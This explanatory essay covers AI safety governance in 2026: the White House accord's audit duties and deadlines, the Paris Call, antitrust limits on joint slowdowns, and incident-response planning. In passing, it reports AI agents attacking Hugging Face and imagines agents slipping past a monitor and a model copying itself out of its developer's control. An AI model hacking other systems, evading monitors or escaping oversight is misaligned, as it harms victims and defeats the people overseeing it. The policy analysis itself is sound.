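Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report their largest training runs, built on the companies' voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). But the order lasted less than 15 months. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

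Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. By July, officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases*. The talks covered benchmarks, timelines, and who could use new models in the United States and abroad.

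### The accord of September 2026 and its first deadlines

The June order gave the government a chance to examine models itself, but the September accord relies on the companies and the people they hire. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as an apparent move in the opposite direction.

The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each accepted four duties. On 3 December they met administration officials and set dates for these duties. The dates in the table come from CNA's report of the White House statement. "Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

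| What each company promised | What the accord leaves open | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment and stop models from hacking | How well the controls must work | A plan for the controls by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems | Whether the team can stop a release | A team by 31 December 2026 |
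| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Who counts as independent, and what the auditor may see | An auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems | What happens if the company doesn't fix them | An "aim" of meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

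The auditor is scheduled to be in place a month before the standards. An auditor who starts on 31 December could spend January helping to write them, but would then be judging its own work.

It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each set its own. The statement, which Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes at greater length, refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which could mean either. If each company sets its own, Alder will use its exam and Birch will use its trials, so the auditors' reports will be hard to compare.

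The promise about the board committee became weaker in December. Under the accord, each company will designate a committee, but the companies only "aim" to have it meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee first met in March could still claim to have kept its commitment.

Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four duties includes publishing the report, so outsiders may learn that an auditor exists without learning what it found. The accord is addressed to every company "training and deploying frontier models", but only six have signed. Crowell & Moring point out that far more companies deploy such models than train them, and it is uncertain whether the deployers will adopt the accord.

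### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and online, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish report based on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the signatories:

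- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society groups: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian list doesn't. Several governments that attended are not on that list, including the United Kingdom, Sierra Leone and the United States, which sent its treasury secretary. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. The text remains open to new signatories.

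ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models, set up ways to shut models down, and strengthen their internal oversight. Unlike the White House accord, the Paris text also includes tasks for governments, which plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

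Governments, developers and researchers would build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. The evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control. The signatories would publish all but the sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository.

Instructions for making a toxin are plainly sensitive, but a developer might also use this last exception to withhold a result that is merely embarrassing. Someone independent would have to decide which results the repository leaves out.

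Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable and no sanctions. Independent experts would examine the models, but no one would check whether the signatories kept their other promises. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement. He thinks it will fail without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards have failed before.

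### One label for several kinds of outside assessment

All three agreements provide for outsiders to assess AI developers. The idea gained prominence on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

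An embedded evaluator would presumably work inside the company for a long time and could watch it train a model. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't see any warnings the company ignored during training.

The governments' versions differ from this one and from each other. Later in September, about 20 countries issued a statement at the United Nations calling for mandatory tests before deployment and evaluations by independent bodies, according to Laurence's *L'IA va-t-elle trop vite ?*. Under the White House accord, an outsider assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intends, while in Paris outsiders assess the models. Macron also announced a separate charter on children, under which companies would accept a "pre-audit" and "pre-certification" before children use their models (quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant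 un risque pour les enfants*, 2026). Certification goes further than the other versions because an assessor could presumably refuse it.

Suppose Birch designed a monitor to catch 90 per cent of its agents' attempts to enter other companies' systems. In one month the agents make 200 attempts, and the monitor catches 180. An auditor checking whether the control operates as intended will pass it, but an evaluator checking whether the model is safe will want to know about the 20 attempts that got through.

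The December statement blurs this distinction further because it describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety". If the auditors take that literally instead of following the accord's original wording, their work will come closer to the Paris version.

The parties use the same label but disagree, mainly about who sets the pass mark and who can read the result. Under the accord, the company sets the pass mark and its board receives the result. The Paris signatories want a common framework and a public repository, and the countries behind the United Nations statement want compulsory tests. A company can still satisfy more than one of these versions with a single evaluator, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI could sign in both Washington and Paris.

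Agreeing to outside assessment in principle before settling the details can be useful. It gives later negotiators an obvious starting point and makes it harder for a company to reject assessment altogether. But the company can still argue about access, publication and who chooses the assessor, and these points determine whether the assessment could ever delay a release.

### What could make a company keep its word

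Conditional promises can protect a company from bearing a burden alone. Altman's pledge to match Anthropic partly does this, although neither his pledge nor Anthropic's is legally binding. Anthropic could offer to have embedded evaluators without its rivals doing the same because the burden on it is about the same either way. Slowing down alone would lose it customers, so Amodei called for coordination on pace.

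A company's reputation gives it another reason to comply, provided that outsiders can tell when it has broken a promise. The December deadlines make broken promises easier to spot. On 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, whereas nobody can easily show that a company's controls are less than "robust". Reputation works less well if all six miss a deadline together, because customers cannot then switch from one of the six to another that met it.

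A company that breaks a promise may also be breaking the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it generally treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC would have a fairly straightforward case if Birch told customers that an auditor was checking its models when it had hired none. If Birch advertised "robust controls" that turned out to be poor, the FTC would first have to establish what customers took the words to mean, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague.

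The FTC usually responds to a company's first deception by obtaining an order against it, and fines the company only if it breaks the order. It is also unclear how willing the agency would be to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials who lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, the task force carrying out the accord. He is well placed to notice a missed deadline, but he serves an administration that prefers companies to police themselves. However, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

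The government can also reward or punish companies through decisions unrelated to the text of a pledge. According to The News International, the Commerce Department lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models in mid-2026, weeks after acting against the models because of geopolitical risks. OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that depends on such decisions has good reason to honour a promise it made at the White House. But the government can use the same power for other purposes, and companies may then focus more on staying in favour than on safety.

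Legislation would be the most reliable support. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation, much like the accord. The accord could help such a bill because six leading developers have already publicly accepted similar duties. It could also slow the bill by letting opponents argue that the companies are already solving the problem.

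### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies agree to release models more slowly, a customer could compare them to oil companies that agree to pump less oil. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. It warns that the accord's promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" may also raise antitrust concerns.

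Besides slower releases, people who bring such suits have to worry that leading companies could agree on rules their smaller rivals can't afford. A $5 million audit is a trivial expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could keep a start-up out of the market.

Defenders of joint standards can answer that a common test lets customers compare products they otherwise couldn't. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn price-fixing outright. If Alder and Birch agree on a test but set their own release dates, customers gain information and the companies still compete. An agreement not to release anything before June would stop them from competing on speed, and its benefit to customers would be harder to prove.

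Two Supreme Court decisions make an agreement on timing even riskier. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the court held that officials' informal approval did not exempt an agreement from antitrust law, so a White House invitation may not protect the six signatories. In 1978, it rejected an engineering society's argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because competition would endanger public safety. That ruling would also count against an AI company that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

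Antitrust law therefore seems a minor obstacle to common tests but a serious one to a joint slowdown. Lawsuits could discourage both, since lawyers may tell companies to avoid meeting competitors until the courts have ruled. Companies could reduce the risk by adopting standards separately, though those standards might then differ, or they could work through an independent organisation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in July 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then discussed how they might cooperate, according to *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026), a French news article. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, which would settle the legal question more securely than an invitation from the president.

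### What governments have agreed with each other

Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from agreeing on limits themselves and then imposing them on companies. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

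Signatories of the September statement at the United Nations, including Germany, Canada, South Africa, Australia and Singapore, supported common standards and sharing reports on serious incidents. According to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026), they also proposed exploring a new international institution that could write standards, help verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached certain levels of capability. President Stubb of Finland favours something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the statement does not specify the institution's form.

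The United States, China, India, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and France did not sign the statement. Karadeglija dates it to the day Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

France hosted the Paris meeting seven weeks later. At least four of the governments that signed there (Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also supported the September statement. In Paris they agreed only to study a mechanism for international cooperation, which is less than an institution with powers of verification. In return, ten companies signed, including two of the leading American developers. Further talks may not bring the countries much closer. Libnanews reports that the United Kingdom wants to take up AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, while Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could monitor models in different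 ways.

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", in line with Trump's order that officials stop using the words "artificial intelligence". China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

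The announcement gave the two governments ways to talk, but it contained no common limit on AI development and no way to verify one. In the RAND model of a race between two countries, each country accelerates if it believes that the other will. The United States could use an incident channel to tell Beijing that an American model has escaped its developer's control. But the channel wouldn't reveal how carefully American companies are testing their next models, which Beijing would need to know before choosing to slow down.

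### When prevention fails

The incident channel is unusual because most safety pledges concern what developers do before an accident. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. Even very reliable prevention will probably fail somewhere. Suppose each of six developers has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. If these risks are independent, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one developer will have such a failure within ten years.

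Mengesha accepts that the policies contain clear internal triggers, such as a test result that requires stronger safeguards. But each policy applies to only one company and deals with dangers one at a time. Mengesha gives the examples of a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how serious the danger is. In such a crisis the people in charge might discuss their options for the first time, without knowing what anyone else planned to do.

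Other fields prepare for emergencies. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard categories for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency. Mengesha concedes that this is harder for AI because its harms often don't fit clear categories.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then use a standard form to file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps that can't be seen from one plan alone. For example, an AI company might plan to switch off its agents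 within an hour of an attack, while its cloud provider planned to wait for a court order before touching the company's servers.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why filing a plan beforehand might help. OpenAI's agents attacked the company from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. A plan could have named the people at each developer whom a victim should contact, though it would not have helped OpenAI detect the attack.

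The Paris text covers some of the same topics, including early warnings, shutdown mechanisms and, as quoted by BetaKit, "collective responses to emerging threats". The White House accord has much less on joint response, and its signatories promised to find and fix problems inside their own companies.

Mengesha argues partly from climate experiments like Barrett and Dannenberg's, in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger line was. Mengesha attributes the collapse to players' doubts about how others would respond, which a registry could reduce. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, not knowing the line also removed each player's selfish reason to contribute, and knowing the others' plans would not have restored it. The registry therefore looks more useful for responding to an accident than for persuading developers to spend more on preventing one.

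Companies may also resist filing honest plans, because they bear the cost of preparation that benefits everyone, and because keeping their intentions vague gives them more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they don't follow their plans.
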